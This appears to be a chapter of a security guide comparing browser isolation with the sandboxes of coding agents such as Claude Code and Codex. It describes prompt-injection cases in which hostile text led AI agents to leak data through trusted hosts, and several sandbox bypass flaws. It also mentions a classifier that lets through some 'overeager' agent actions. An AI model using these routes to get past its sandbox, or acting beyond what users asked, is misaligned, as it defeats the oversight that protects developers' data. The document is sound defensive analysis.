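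ForcedLeak exploited a maintenance error in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Salesforce's policy still trusted a domain whose registration the company had allowed to expire, and anyone could have bought it for about $5, The Hacker News (2025) reported. A stranger could submit hostile text through a Salesforce customer's web form, and when an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, the agent could send sales contacts to the domain's new owner.

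Noma Security reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and published it in September. Salesforce recovered the domain and began checking the agents' output against a list of trusted addresses. Websites had also left expired domains on their trusted lists before. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues studied archived policies from 10,000 popular sites and found that attackers could get round seemingly secure lists through expired or misspelled domains.

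In the third case, CamoLeak, the weak entry in the list of trusted hosts was an image proxy that GitHub had built partly for safety. GitHub's policy blocked images from hosts that GitHub did not own, so GitHub used the proxy to fetch outside images for project pages. The proxy accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed, but GitHub signed addresses for images on anyone's server, so a signature did not show that the server receiving the request could be trusted. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that hidden text in a proposed code change could make Copilot Chat leak source code and secrets from a reader's private repositories through the proxy.

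The company found the flaw in June 2025, and GitHub had fixed it by 14 August by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), a record in a public register of AI incidents, dates the disclosure to 8 October. GitHub's fix is the most convincing of the three because it removes the channel instead of correcting one list entry. Users lost little, since a chat about code rarely needs images.

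Microsoft corrected one entry, but a year after EchoLeak its policy again allowed a host that would contact other hosts on a stranger's behalf. In June 2026 Varonis, a data-security company, disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise search of Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. According to a Varonis article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the relay this time was a Bing image-search service. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft has since fixed it.

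### The case for keeping a list

Even so, an open network is not a better default. As one participant in the old argument over CSP's purpose put it, "speedbumps are not useless". In EchoLeak and CamoLeak, the policy blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. The researchers had to find a particular service that would pass the data on, and once they had reported it, the vendor could fix the flaw for every customer. Without a list of trusted hosts, they could have sent the data to any server.

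Weichselbaum and colleagues were also less opposed to host lists than the title of their 2016 study suggests. They rejected the lists as the main defence against injected scripts, but recommended adding a second policy with a host list when a security team wants central control over where scripts come from. The browser then blocks any script that doesn't satisfy both policies. The study's finding about very short lists is further evidence that an entry can be useful if somebody has a specific reason for it.

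A short list can still be too broad. The package registry and the code host on the upgrade task's list both serve the public and may accept uploads. The company could replace the registry with an internal mirror that supplies packages but accepts nothing from the sandbox. It could also replace the code host with a gateway that reaches only the project's own repository. For any remaining host, an administrator would have to check whether strangers can have accounts there and whether it fetches other addresses on request, as some hosts allowed by agent runtimes do.

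Someone also has to keep the list current. Salesforce's expired domain shows the danger of leaving an entry on the list too long, and Google's five revisions in a year show how much work a changing application can create. A list that is too strict is also risky, because developers whose installations keep failing may decide to allow all hosts so they can get their work done.

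## Chromium's process sandbox and Site Isolation

The same-origin policy and CSP are only as reliable as the code that enforces them. Until 2008, the major browsers ran that code in the same process as the code that handled hostile pages. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps other programs from reading. The operating system put no such barrier between parts of the same process, so an attacker could use a serious bug in the image decoder, for example, to take over the whole browser, and often gained the same access to files as the user.

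Google's Chrome, released in 2008, put a boundary inside the browser. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes the design of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome. At first the boundary protected the user's machine from web pages. In 2018 Google extended it to protect websites from one another.

### Protecting the machine

In Chromium, a renderer process does the complicated work on untrusted input, such as parsing HTML, decoding images and running JavaScript, inside a sandbox that denies it nearly all direct access to the machine. The privileged browser process manages cookies, saved passwords, files, windows and network connections. When a page needs one of these, its renderer must request it from the browser process.

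The browser process avoids complicated work on untrusted input, a practice that Chromium later made into a guideline called the Rule of 2. To show a site's icon, the browser process downloads the file, has a renderer decode it, and then copies the decoded pixels to the screen. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the decoder therefore gains control of only the renderer.

Barth and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew of an unpatched bug and could run any code in the renderer. Even then, the attacker should not be able to install lasting malware, record what the user types into other programs, or read the user's files.

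A renderer starts with no access to the user's files, and the user grants access in the course of ordinary actions. For example, when the user picks a photo to upload in a dialog displayed by the browser process, the renderer gets access to that photo without a second prompt, but not to the others in the folder. Downloads go to a designated directory, where the browser process refuses certain file names that could give the renderer more power. Protected paths serve a similar purpose in an agent sandbox.

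To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues classified 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in a single year. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) were in components that Chromium puts in the sandbox. Another 11 were in browser-process components, and 8 of those came from passing poorly checked input to the operating system. More sandboxing would not have helped with these 8, because some privileged program eventually has to make such calls to the operating system.

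Plug-ins such as Flash Player were the one large exception to this design. They ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges, because existing plug-ins and sites depended on that. A bug in a plug-in could still let an attacker install malware. Users could turn on an experimental option to sandbox plug-ins, but this could make them unstable. An agent vendor creates the same kind of gap by exempting a tool from the sandbox to keep it working.

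### One site's data beside another's

The 2008 design did not protect websites from each other once an attacker controlled a renderer. Chromium used roughly one renderer per tab, even when the page in that tab embedded pages from other sites in frames. The browser process let each renderer act for any site, so a compromised renderer could obtain the cookies and saved passwords of every site.

Before Chromium's first release, its team found a flaw in how renderers handled XML, a common data format. The flaw let a page pull in content from other addresses. The browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk but carried out requests for other websites' data.

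Barth and colleagues had deliberately left this problem out of scope. Earlier research browsers had separated sites, but they could not display many existing pages, so few people would have used them. Malware was also a more urgent danger at the time.

### What Spectre changed

Until 2018, reading another site's data from a shared renderer required a bug in the browser. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed that January, made it possible without one.

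Processors save time by predicting which way a program will branch and running ahead on the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes wrong predictions that make the processor access data the program may not read, then infers the data from small timing differences caused by the traces. Researchers showed that JavaScript on a web page could carry out this attack. Chromium's *Site Isolation* explains that such attacks can read a renderer's memory even if Chrome has no bugs.

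Browser makers first tried to make the attack harder. They reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages could use and removed a feature that could serve as a clock, which disrupted legitimate applications such as AutoCAD. They also changed their JavaScript compilers to block dangerous predictions, which slowed some programs by up to 15%. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov argue in *Site Isolation* (2019) that neither approach could cover the growing number of variants of the attack.

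Chrome's developers instead assumed that a page can read everything in its own process, and kept other sites' data out of that process. Once this was in place, they restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler changes, because the process boundary made it safe to be more permissive inside it.

Chrome had isolated sites by default on desktop computers for almost three years before anyone published a working browser attack that read data the attacker could not otherwise access. *Spook.js* (Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022) dates the first such attack to March 2021.

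### Site Isolation step by step

Google had begun Site Isolation years before Spectre, to defend against compromised renderers. Suppose the online shop's page includes a frame from a bank, where the customer approves a payment.

First, the browser process locks each renderer to one site. A site is the scheme plus the registered domain, which makes it broader than an origin. For example, `https://pay.example.com:8000` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. Reis and colleagues chose this grouping because as many as 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets a page change its origin while it runs, and stricter separation would have broken some of those pages.

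Second, the bank's frame moves out of the shop's process into a separate one. The shop's process keeps only a stand-in for the frame, and the browser process passes any messages between the two. This was the most disruptive change, because many features had been written for pages that ran in a single process. Even when a user searches for a word on the page, the browser process must now collect results from several renderers without revealing to the shop whether the word appears in the bank's frame.

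Third, the browser keeps one site's sensitive responses out of another site's process. Pages may load images and scripts from other sites, so a hostile page could request a bank statement as if it were an image. The statement wouldn't appear on the screen, but it would be in the hostile page's memory, where a Spectre attack could read it. A filter called Cross-Origin Read Blocking stops such responses before they reach the renderer.

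The filter covers HTML and two common data formats, JSON and XML. Servers often mislabel scripts as HTML, so the filter also checks the beginning of the response. Relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, and the extra check reduced this to less than 1%. If the filter can't confirm the type, it usually lets the response through, so some private data may still reach the wrong process. Site Isolation is not designed to keep out images and media from other sites.

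Fourth, the browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer serves and checks requests for cookies, passwords or microphone access against that record. A renderer that is working correctly would not request another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down.

Browser extensions made the fourth step harder. Chrome had let them insert scripts into a page and use those scripts to fetch data from other sites. The browser process could not distinguish an extension's request from one sent by an attacker who had taken over the same renderer. Google therefore began requiring extensions to send such requests from their own processes.

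Chrome's team received nine reports of ways around the same-origin policy in the six months before Site Isolation launched in mid-2018. It received two in the six months afterwards, and Site Isolation limited the damage from both. These numbers are small, but the design clearly addresses this type of bug. Some researchers looked for ways around Site Isolation instead. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* reports that by late 2019 Google had fixed Site Isolation bypasses in several browser features, including payment handling and WebSockets.

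### What it cost

Reis and colleagues measured the overhead among Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018. A quarter of page loads were faster than the 25th-percentile times in the table.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
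| The same after pressing Back or Forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Total memory use rose by 9 to 13%, and page loads slowed by no more than 2.25% overall. Back and forward navigation slowed more noticeably because the browser often already has the page, which makes the time needed to start a process harder to hide. In a separate laboratory test, one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory. Real users saw a smaller increase because Chrome can share a process among frames from the same site in different tabs. Chrome also keeps a spare process ready.

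The engineering burden was much larger. The project took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Much of that work went into separating features that had been developed together. Agent vendors can avoid some of this work if they choose their boundaries before customers depend on looser ones.

### Two ways of grouping pages badly

The first remaining gap is that Site Isolation lets hosts share a process if they share a registered domain. At a university like Barth's, the students' pages and a grading application on another host can therefore run in the same process, even though the same-origin policy separates them.

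Agarwal and colleagues exploited this gap with an attack called Spook.js. They showed that a personal page on a university's domain could read data from the university's staff portal in a neighbouring tab, including bank account numbers and pay records. In another test, they recovered an image that a user had uploaded to Google. This worked because Google stored the image on a domain that also served personal web pages.

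Chrome also let extensions share processes with one another. A malicious extension that had requested no permissions could therefore read a user's master password for the LastPass password manager. The Hacker News (2021) reported that in July 2021 Google stopped extensions from sharing processes.

Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told The Record, in *New CPU side-channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature*, that Spook.js does not break Site Isolation, because it cannot reach properly isolated sites. The error was to assume that everyone who publishes on the same domain trusts one another. Reis and colleagues had acknowledged this limit in 2019 and hoped to let some origins opt into stricter separation, though an opt-in protects only the universities that know about it.

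Apple's Safari instead started a new process for each tab, according to All About Circuits. *iLeakage* (Kim, van Schaik and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to bring pages from different domains into the same process, which let a hostile page read passwords, inbox contents and location data from popular services. How a user arranges pages into tabs is a poor guide to who owns the data in those pages.

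### Phones and other browsers in 2026

Site Isolation is still less complete on phones, which have less memory. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists it as the default for all sites on desktop computers, but on Android only for sites that users log into. Google later added sites where people log in through another company's account. This is a reasonable compromise if a device doesn't have enough memory for full isolation, because it protects the most private data first.

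Mozilla followed Google in 2021 by adding Site Isolation to desktop Firefox, having concluded that only separate operating-system processes could give the necessary protection (The Hacker News, 2021). Firefox on Android is further behind than the release notes for version 147 suggested. In those notes, quoted in the forum post *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android* (2026), Mozilla promised the same safeguards as on the desktop.

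In August, however, Mozilla (2026) explained that the ordinary release used the new architecture with site isolation turned off. Users could try experimental partial isolation, which separated only sites that Firefox classified as high-value. One tester complained of slower browsing and heavier battery use. Mozilla still intends to make isolation the default. An agent sandbox can likewise include a protection without applying it by default, which matters when comparing products.

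Developers were still adding site isolation to WebKit, the engine in Safari. In October 2025, *Add preference for always isolating some sites when shared process site isolation is enabled* (Nham, 2025) proposed a setting to isolate some sites while others shared a process, and developers adopted it within a week. In February 2026 they were still fixing a conflict between site isolation and another security feature, Enhanced Security (ronan_turner, 2026, *Fix Site Isolation compatibility with Enhanced Security*). In *Site isolation*, a message to WebKit's developers, Christensen (2025) reported seeing no progress in about two years on systems other than Apple's.

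### Separating workloads by who owns the data

The problem also arises outside browsers. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code, can run different customers' programs in the same process to save memory and start them quickly. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that the company moves some programs into separate processes, for instance while a developer is using the debugger.

In research that Cloudflare (2026) described in August, one of the researchers' programs used a Spectre attack to read a login token from another of their programs. The attack touched no customer data, but the researchers concluded that Cloudflare's method of deciding when to isolate a program had been insufficient. The company has since improved that method and added memory protection within each process, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack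 in the previous three years.

A hosted agent service should therefore give each customer's code at least its own process, and preferably its own virtual machine, since agents run whole programs, not just scripts. Firecracker starts virtual machines quickly enough to make this practical. The vendor also has to examine any services that customers' containers share.

A developer's laptop can also hold data from several owners. If a freelancer works for two clients, an agent running one client's tests should not be able to read the other client's repository. The history of browser security supports giving each repository its own sandbox by default, containing only that repository's files and credentials. The user could give the agent access to a second folder by selecting it, much as they select a file in a browser's upload dialog.

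This default would not fully protect the upgrade task. A sandbox for each repository leaves the new library beside the project's source code and token, just as Site Isolation leaves an advertiser's script in the same process as the site that included it. The way browsers handle login cookies is a better model for the token. A site can mark its login cookie as HttpOnly, which hides it from scripts. Under Site Isolation, that cookie never enters the renderer, and code outside the renderer attaches it to requests.

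Ghosh's placeholder does the same for an agent's credentials. Hostile code can still misuse a credential while running, but can't steal it. The developer could go further and run the tests in a sandbox that can't use the token, then push the finished code from another.

### Assuming that the sandboxed side is compromised

Chromium's browser process uses its own records to decide what a renderer may access, so a compromised renderer gains nothing by pretending to serve another site. An egress proxy should work the same way. If code in the sandbox can specify its own project to the proxy or edit the allowlist file, an attacker who controls that code can change what the proxy allows. Programs on the host should also treat files written by an agent as untrusted.

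The privileged code in a sandbox also has to handle its input carefully. The 8 poorly checked system calls in the 2008 study and the later bypasses of Site Isolation were failures in that code. An egress proxy is similarly exposed because it reads host names and requests that hostile code may have written. It should support few features and reject anything it can't interpret with certainty.

Chromium's practice of shutting down a misbehaving renderer is harder to copy in an agent sandbox. It works in Chromium because a healthy renderer has its own checks and should never make a forbidden request. In an agent sandbox, ordinary code often tries to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist, for example when a package reports usage statistics, and stopping every such run would drive users to turn the sandbox off. An attempt to use another project's credential is much less likely to be innocent,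 so a sandbox could reasonably stop the run and alert the developer.

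## Claude Code's local sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs on the developer's own machine. Like Chromium's, it leaves a privileged program outside, in this case the agent program, which has all of the developer's access. The sandbox confines only the shell commands that the agent starts.

The most important default is that the sandbox is off. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that a developer can turn it on in a settings file or from a menu during a session, though the menu choice applies only to the current project. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. Outside WSL2, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. The other defaults therefore protect only developers who turn the sandbox on or whose employer requires it.

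### What a sandboxed command can reach

| Permission | Default once the sandbox is on |
|---|---|
| Writing files | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added, except protected paths |
| Reading files | Most of the computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials |
| Network | Only through an egress proxy, whose domain allowlist starts empty |
| Environment variables | All those Claude Code inherited, including any secrets |

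During the upgrade task, the new library's tests could not alter the developer's other projects, but they could read them, along with the SSH keys and the access token. Keeping all of this secret would depend almost entirely on the network rule. Sun made the same choice about environment variables in HotJava and soon reversed it.

Development tools need some files outside the project, such as installed compilers, so blocking all reads outside the project would break ordinary work. Few tools need the developer's cloud credentials, but Anthropic includes no built-in list of credentials to block, so the developer has to name each file and variable. A broader setting blocks commands from reading the home directory and other places that hold user files, except the working directories.

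The sandbox does not cover Claude's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages, which follow permission rules instead. A developer who blocks a credentials file for shell commands must also block it for the file-reading tool, and the domain allowlist does not limit the web-fetching tool. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other tools) also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access.

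### How a connection leaves

The operating system blocks direct connections. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own network with no outside connection, and a small relay program carries traffic to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested host name against the allowlist.

Claude Code sets environment variables that direct package managers and similar tools to the proxy. A program that ignores these variables cannot connect, even to an allowed host. The sandbox also blocks UDP, the protocol that ordinary DNS lookups use. These restrictions make some tools less convenient to use, but they follow the deny-by-default approach that Dean and colleagues recommended.

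If a command tries to reach a host that is not on the list, it waits for a decision. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude must name the hosts a command needs, and a second model, called a classifier, reviews them together with the command. The classifier's approval covers only that command, not the whole session. Anthropic estimates that the classifier lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted.

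rulestack (2026), a software blogger, reported in August that auto mode had become Claude Code's default, so for many developers a model now answers the question. A third mode, which skips permission prompts, allows unlisted hosts unless the developer or an administrator has locked the list. An empty allowlist in that mode gives no protection by itself.

### When the sandbox fails or gets in the way

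If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. This is the opposite of the proxy's behavior. Linux users have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu need an extra security rule before bubblewrap works, so the sandbox could plausibly fail to start. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code exit when this happens.

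A command may also fail because the sandbox blocked something it needed. Claude sees the error and can ask to run the command again outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. In a terminal session, the permission mode determines who approves the second attempt.

| Permission mode | Who approves the unsandboxed attempt |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The developer |
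| Auto | The classifier |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, and the command runs |
| Don't ask | Nobody, and Claude Code refuses |

If the developer has already allowed a command to run without a prompt, the same rule also lets it run outside the sandbox, which few people would expect. Anthropic acknowledges a wider weakness in this design, which is that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get the privileged program to run something unsandboxed. "Strict sandbox mode" turns off these second attempts to run a command outside the sandbox.

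The sandbox can push developers toward exceptions when their tests use a local database. Suppose the tests in the upgrade task need a database already running on the developer's machine. On macOS, the developer can allow local connections, but this opens every local port. On Linux, that setting has no effect and most database drivers do not use the proxy, so the developer must either have the test command start its own database or run the tests outside the sandbox, where a hostile library would have full access. Neither system lets the developer give these drivers access to only the database's port, which is all the task needs.

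Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. But when the developer turns on the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, since the boundary limits the damage they can do. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in use inside the company, according to Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the launch announcement.

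The figure is plausible for developers who work as Anthropic's staff do, but a team whose tools often need new hosts or local services would probably see a smaller drop in prompts. Fewer prompts should help people pay attention to those that remain, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

### An empty list that allowed everything

The first of three design errors affected users who wanted no network access at all. Claude Code builds its sandbox with an open-source library, sandbox-runtime. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a database of security flaws, explains that the library did not properly enforce its network restrictions if the policy listed no allowed domains. An empty list should have blocked all network access, but it let sandboxed code reach the network freely.

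The user bendrucker raised the problem on GitHub on 18 November 2025, according to *allowedDomains*, an account by a researcher who reported it independently three days later. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November and Claude Code on 26 November. Claude Code's release note described a change to how the proxy handled DNS but did not mention security.

The researcher also objected to the severity score. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the vulnerability at 1.8 out of 10. GitLab gives it 2.3 on an older version of the scale, assuming that an attacker needs local access and high privileges. That assumption suits most software, but an agent sandbox exists because code already running on the machine may be hostile. The scores understate how serious the failure was for users who relied on the sandbox to keep secrets from leaking.

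Agent vendors have not settled on one meaning for an empty list, which creates a risk similar to that of CSP's permissive defaults. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* documents a setting with the same name as Claude Code's, `allowedDomains`, in which an empty list deliberately allows every domain. A developer who copied an empty list from one product to the other would get the opposite of what they intended. A safer design would allow every domain only when someone explicitly writes "all", and would treat an empty or missing list as "none".

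### Two readings of one host name

The second error was in how the proxy compared host names. The filter and the operating system's resolver parsed a specially formed name as ending at different points, so the filter approved it as part of an allowed domain, but the resolver resolved it to the attacker's host. The flaw affected users who had allowed a domain and all its subdomains. Combined with a prompt injection, it could have let an attacker steal source code and credentials.

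The mismatch resembles the one between browsers and plug-ins that Jackson and colleagues exploited. Pinning addresses would not have helped Claude Code here, because its two components already interpreted the name differently. The proxy needs to reject malformed names and then pass the exact name it checked to the program that makes the connection.

Aonan Guan, the researcher who published the flaw, says it was present from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers both sides of the dispute that followed. Guan says version 2.1.90 fixed the flaw in April 2026, around the time of Guan's own report, and complains that Anthropic didn't give it an identifier in the public CVE catalogue or mention it in the release notes. Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate.

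Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the problem before Guan submitted the report on 3 April. It said the fix appeared in the library's public code on 27 March and reached users in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. If those dates are right, they explain why Anthropic treated the report as a duplicate. The complaint about notice still stands, because few users would learn from a change in a public code repository that their allowlist could have failed for the past five months, or that they may need to replace credentials.

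Guan made the same criticism of how Anthropic handled the empty-list flaw. Anthropic assigned the flaw's CVE identifier to the library, whose name many Claude Code users would not recognise, so teams that relied on the strict setting received no direct warning. Users of an agent sandbox need a public warning like the one CERT gave users of Java applets, because they may have trusted a setting that did not work and let the agent run unwatched.

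### A settings file that did not exist yet

The third error involved writing files. Claude Code's project settings can include hooks that run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox was supposed to stop commands from changing the files that hold those settings. But OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) reports that on Linux the sandbox failed to protect the main project settings file if it was missing at startup.

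Hostile code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run with the developer's access the next time the developer started Claude Code. The database published the flaw on 6 February 2026 with a severity of 7.7, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2. The designers understood the danger, since they had protected a second settings file in the same directory, but they had assumed that the first file would already exist.

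This mistake is easier to make on Linux than on macOS. On macOS, Seatbelt checks a rule when a program tries to write, so the file need not exist beforehand. On Linux, the sandbox now puts an empty, read-only file in place of a missing one while a command runs. If something kills the session before it cleans up, these empty files remain and can prevent Claude Code from saving later settings, but that is an acceptable drawback for protecting files that don't exist yet.

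The current list of protected paths is much longer. It includes Claude Code's settings, hooks and custom commands, the shell's startup files, the settings directories of two popular code editors, and the parts of a Git repository that can cause programs to run. Developers can exempt one of these paths only by turning off all file restrictions. An ordinary Git merge sometimes fails as a result, and Claude may then offer to repeat it outside the sandbox.

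The documented list does not include the workflow files that a code host runs after a push. Developers should therefore review changes to those files before pushing, even if every command ran in the sandbox.

Protected paths stop sandboxed code from rewriting the sandbox's rules, but they do not control what the repository contained when the developer downloaded it. By default, a project's own settings can exempt commands from the sandbox. Until version 2.1.285, they could also turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had disabled them. When an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code now ignores project settings that would loosen it. Ignoring them would be a better default for everyone, because the developer may not trust the repository's author.

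Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code processing input from a project before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a hook in a downloaded repository ran at startup. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the developer's consent before reading the project's configuration.

Later flaws arose from interactions between the sandboxed commands and the unsandboxed program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes one that let the two together write outside the project without the user's approval, though neither could do so alone, which made the unsandboxed program a confused deputy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records another escape in July, and rulestack describes another on macOS that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.251. As long as Claude's editing tool runs outside the sandbox, it has to treat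 everything that sandboxed commands leave behind as hostile input.

Anthropic concludes from failures across its products that the established isolation tools worked, while its own code around them had flaws. The three errors fit this pattern, since none required a weakness in Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

### Local addresses and stricter lists

Until version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed host name resolved to. It now looks up the name after the allowlist check and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. These include the machine's own addresses and the address from which cloud servers can get credentials. The change gives services on the developer's machine some protection from DNS rebinding.

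The rule is narrower than the browser's Local Network Access permission. The proxy still connects to an allowed name that resolves to another machine on a private network, since developers often use internal package registries and code hosts. That exception is reasonable if an administrator chose the name, but less so if a developer approved it in a hurry. The proxy also skips the check when it sends traffic through a company's own proxy, because the company's proxy looks up the name. The company then needs an equivalent rule in its own proxy.

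With a strict allowlist, available since version 2.1.219, developers don't have to decide whether to allow new hosts. The proxy refuses every unlisted host in every permission mode, and Claude cannot request an exception for a single command. Administrators can separately make Claude Code accept allowed domains only from the company's settings. For the upgrade task, a strict list containing only an internal package mirror would mean developers don't have to judge unfamiliar host names while waiting for a test to finish, though someone would have to build and maintain the mirror.

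### Credentials that stay outside

Credential masking protects the token in the upgrade task by replacing it with a placeholder, as Ghosh's sandbox does. The developer names the variable that holds the token, Claude Code creates a new placeholder for each session, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to chosen hosts.

The proxy has to read encrypted requests to make the replacement, so the developer must also turn on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt them. If the developer forgets, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the token isn't exposed. Some Amazon cloud requests carry a signature calculated from their contents, so the proxy calculates a new signature with the real key.

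Claude Code accepts masking rules only from the user, an administrator or the options used to start the program. It ignores rules in a repository because they could make the proxy send a real credential to a host chosen by the repository's author.

Some defaults are less strict. If the developer does not specify hosts for a credential, the proxy supplies the real value to every host on the allowlist. Masking can also use a pattern to find and hide a secret within a larger configuration file. If nothing matches the pattern, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable, except on macOS, where file restrictions normally block masked files completely. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent. A developer who expects the secret to be there should choose the setting that blocks the file.

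As with Ghosh's design, hostile code can still misuse the token while the tests run. It can also send source code to an allowed host that accepts uploads, and it may not need the developer's token to do so.

### The limits Anthropic admits

At launch, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". The default rules do not justify such a firm promise, because commands can read the keys and could send them to any allowed host that accepts uploads. The current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

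Claude Code's documentation warns that allowing a broad domain, such as a large code host, can create a path for exfiltration. It also warns that the proxy decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name the command supplies and, by default, does not inspect encrypted traffic. Code may therefore be able to reach an unlisted server through a connection that appears to go to a listed one. The experimental decryption used for masking does not add content filtering. A company can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic, but the replacement must then provide its own allowlist and local-address check, because Claude Code's no longer apply to that traffic.

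Exceptions can also undo the file restrictions. For example, according to the documentation, allowing sandboxed commands to use the local connection that controls Docker, a program for running containers, effectively gives them access to the whole machine.

For unattended work, Anthropic says the shell sandbox is not sufficient on its own and recommends a boundary around the entire Claude Code process. This can be a virtual machine, a container or the same sandbox-runtime library, which then also restricts the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. In this mode, the library blocks the network by default, so the user must allow at least the model provider's host. On Linux, it determines which files to protect only at launch and does not protect files in a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review whatever the session created before running Claude Code there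 again.

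## OpenAI Codex and network access that is off by default

OpenAI's Codex runs on the developer's machine (as a command-line tool, editor extension or desktop app) or in OpenAI's cloud. The local version sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, as Claude Code does. Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, Codex's is on from the first run, and commands inside it have no network access.

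### The local defaults

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described the settings below in June 2026. Codex suggests them for folders under version control. For other folders it suggests a read-only mode, presumably because the developer has no earlier version to restore.

| Permission | Local default |
|---|---|
| Writing files | The workspace (the current directory and temporary directories), except protected paths |
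| Reading files | Most of the computer |
| Network for commands | None |
| Web search | Results from a cache |
| Anything beyond these limits | Codex asks the user |

PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* reports that the desktop app can read any file on the user's computer, even in its most restrictive mode. In the upgrade task, the new library's tests could therefore read the developer's SSH keys but would have no network connection to send them over. The secrecy of these files depends on the network rule in both Codex and Claude Code, but only Codex applies it by default.

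The same rule stops the agent from downloading the new library, so Codex has to prompt the developer for approval. An approved command can run outside the sandbox, so allowing an installation may give the package's install scripts much more than a connection to the registry.

According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command if macOS cannot enforce the chosen policy. Claude Code, by default, runs commands unprotected when its sandbox cannot start. Codex's choice is more annoying but safer, because the developer finds out that the protection isn't working. Codex also has a native Windows sandbox, but on machines where its stronger mode is unavailable, the fallback mode isolates the network less well.

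Web search is separate from the network rule for commands. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to put hostile text in front of the agent at short notice. The search also sends no request to the page's own server, which could otherwise receive private data in the URL. The stored pages can still contain prompt injections, and OpenAI advises users to treat them as untrusted. Giving Codex full access to the machine removes the network restriction on commands and also switches search to live pages by default.

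### Changes since mid-2026

OpenAI is developing permission profiles, which are named sets of file and network rules, to replace these settings. The profiles were still in beta in July 2026. The three built-in profiles allow reading only, writing in the workspace, or unrestricted access. In a custom profile, the network stays off unless the user turns it on. A custom profile can also block reading outside the workspace, apart from the system files that common tools need. This would close the largest gap in the current defaults, but users have to write the rule themselves.

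If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the newer profile. A developer could write a profile that hides every password file in a project and lose the protection because of a forgotten line in another file. It would be safer for Codex to stop with an error when it finds both.

The local defaults seem to have stayed the same. UT Austin's September course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, still list workspace writing, approval on request and no network access as the settings of a fresh installation. On 18 November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described file and network limits that the user controls, with an example of running an MCP server inside the sandbox. The example is useful because permission profiles govern only the commands Codex runs, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser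 tools have separate controls.

### Two phases in the cloud

In mid-2026, OpenAI described a cloud task as having two phases. First, setup scripts install the packages the project needs. These scripts have full internet access and can use any secrets the developer has configured, such as a password for a private registry. OpenAI then removes the secrets, cuts off internet access and hands control to the agent, which edits the code and runs the tests offline. The container holds the code supplied for the task but none of the developer's other files.

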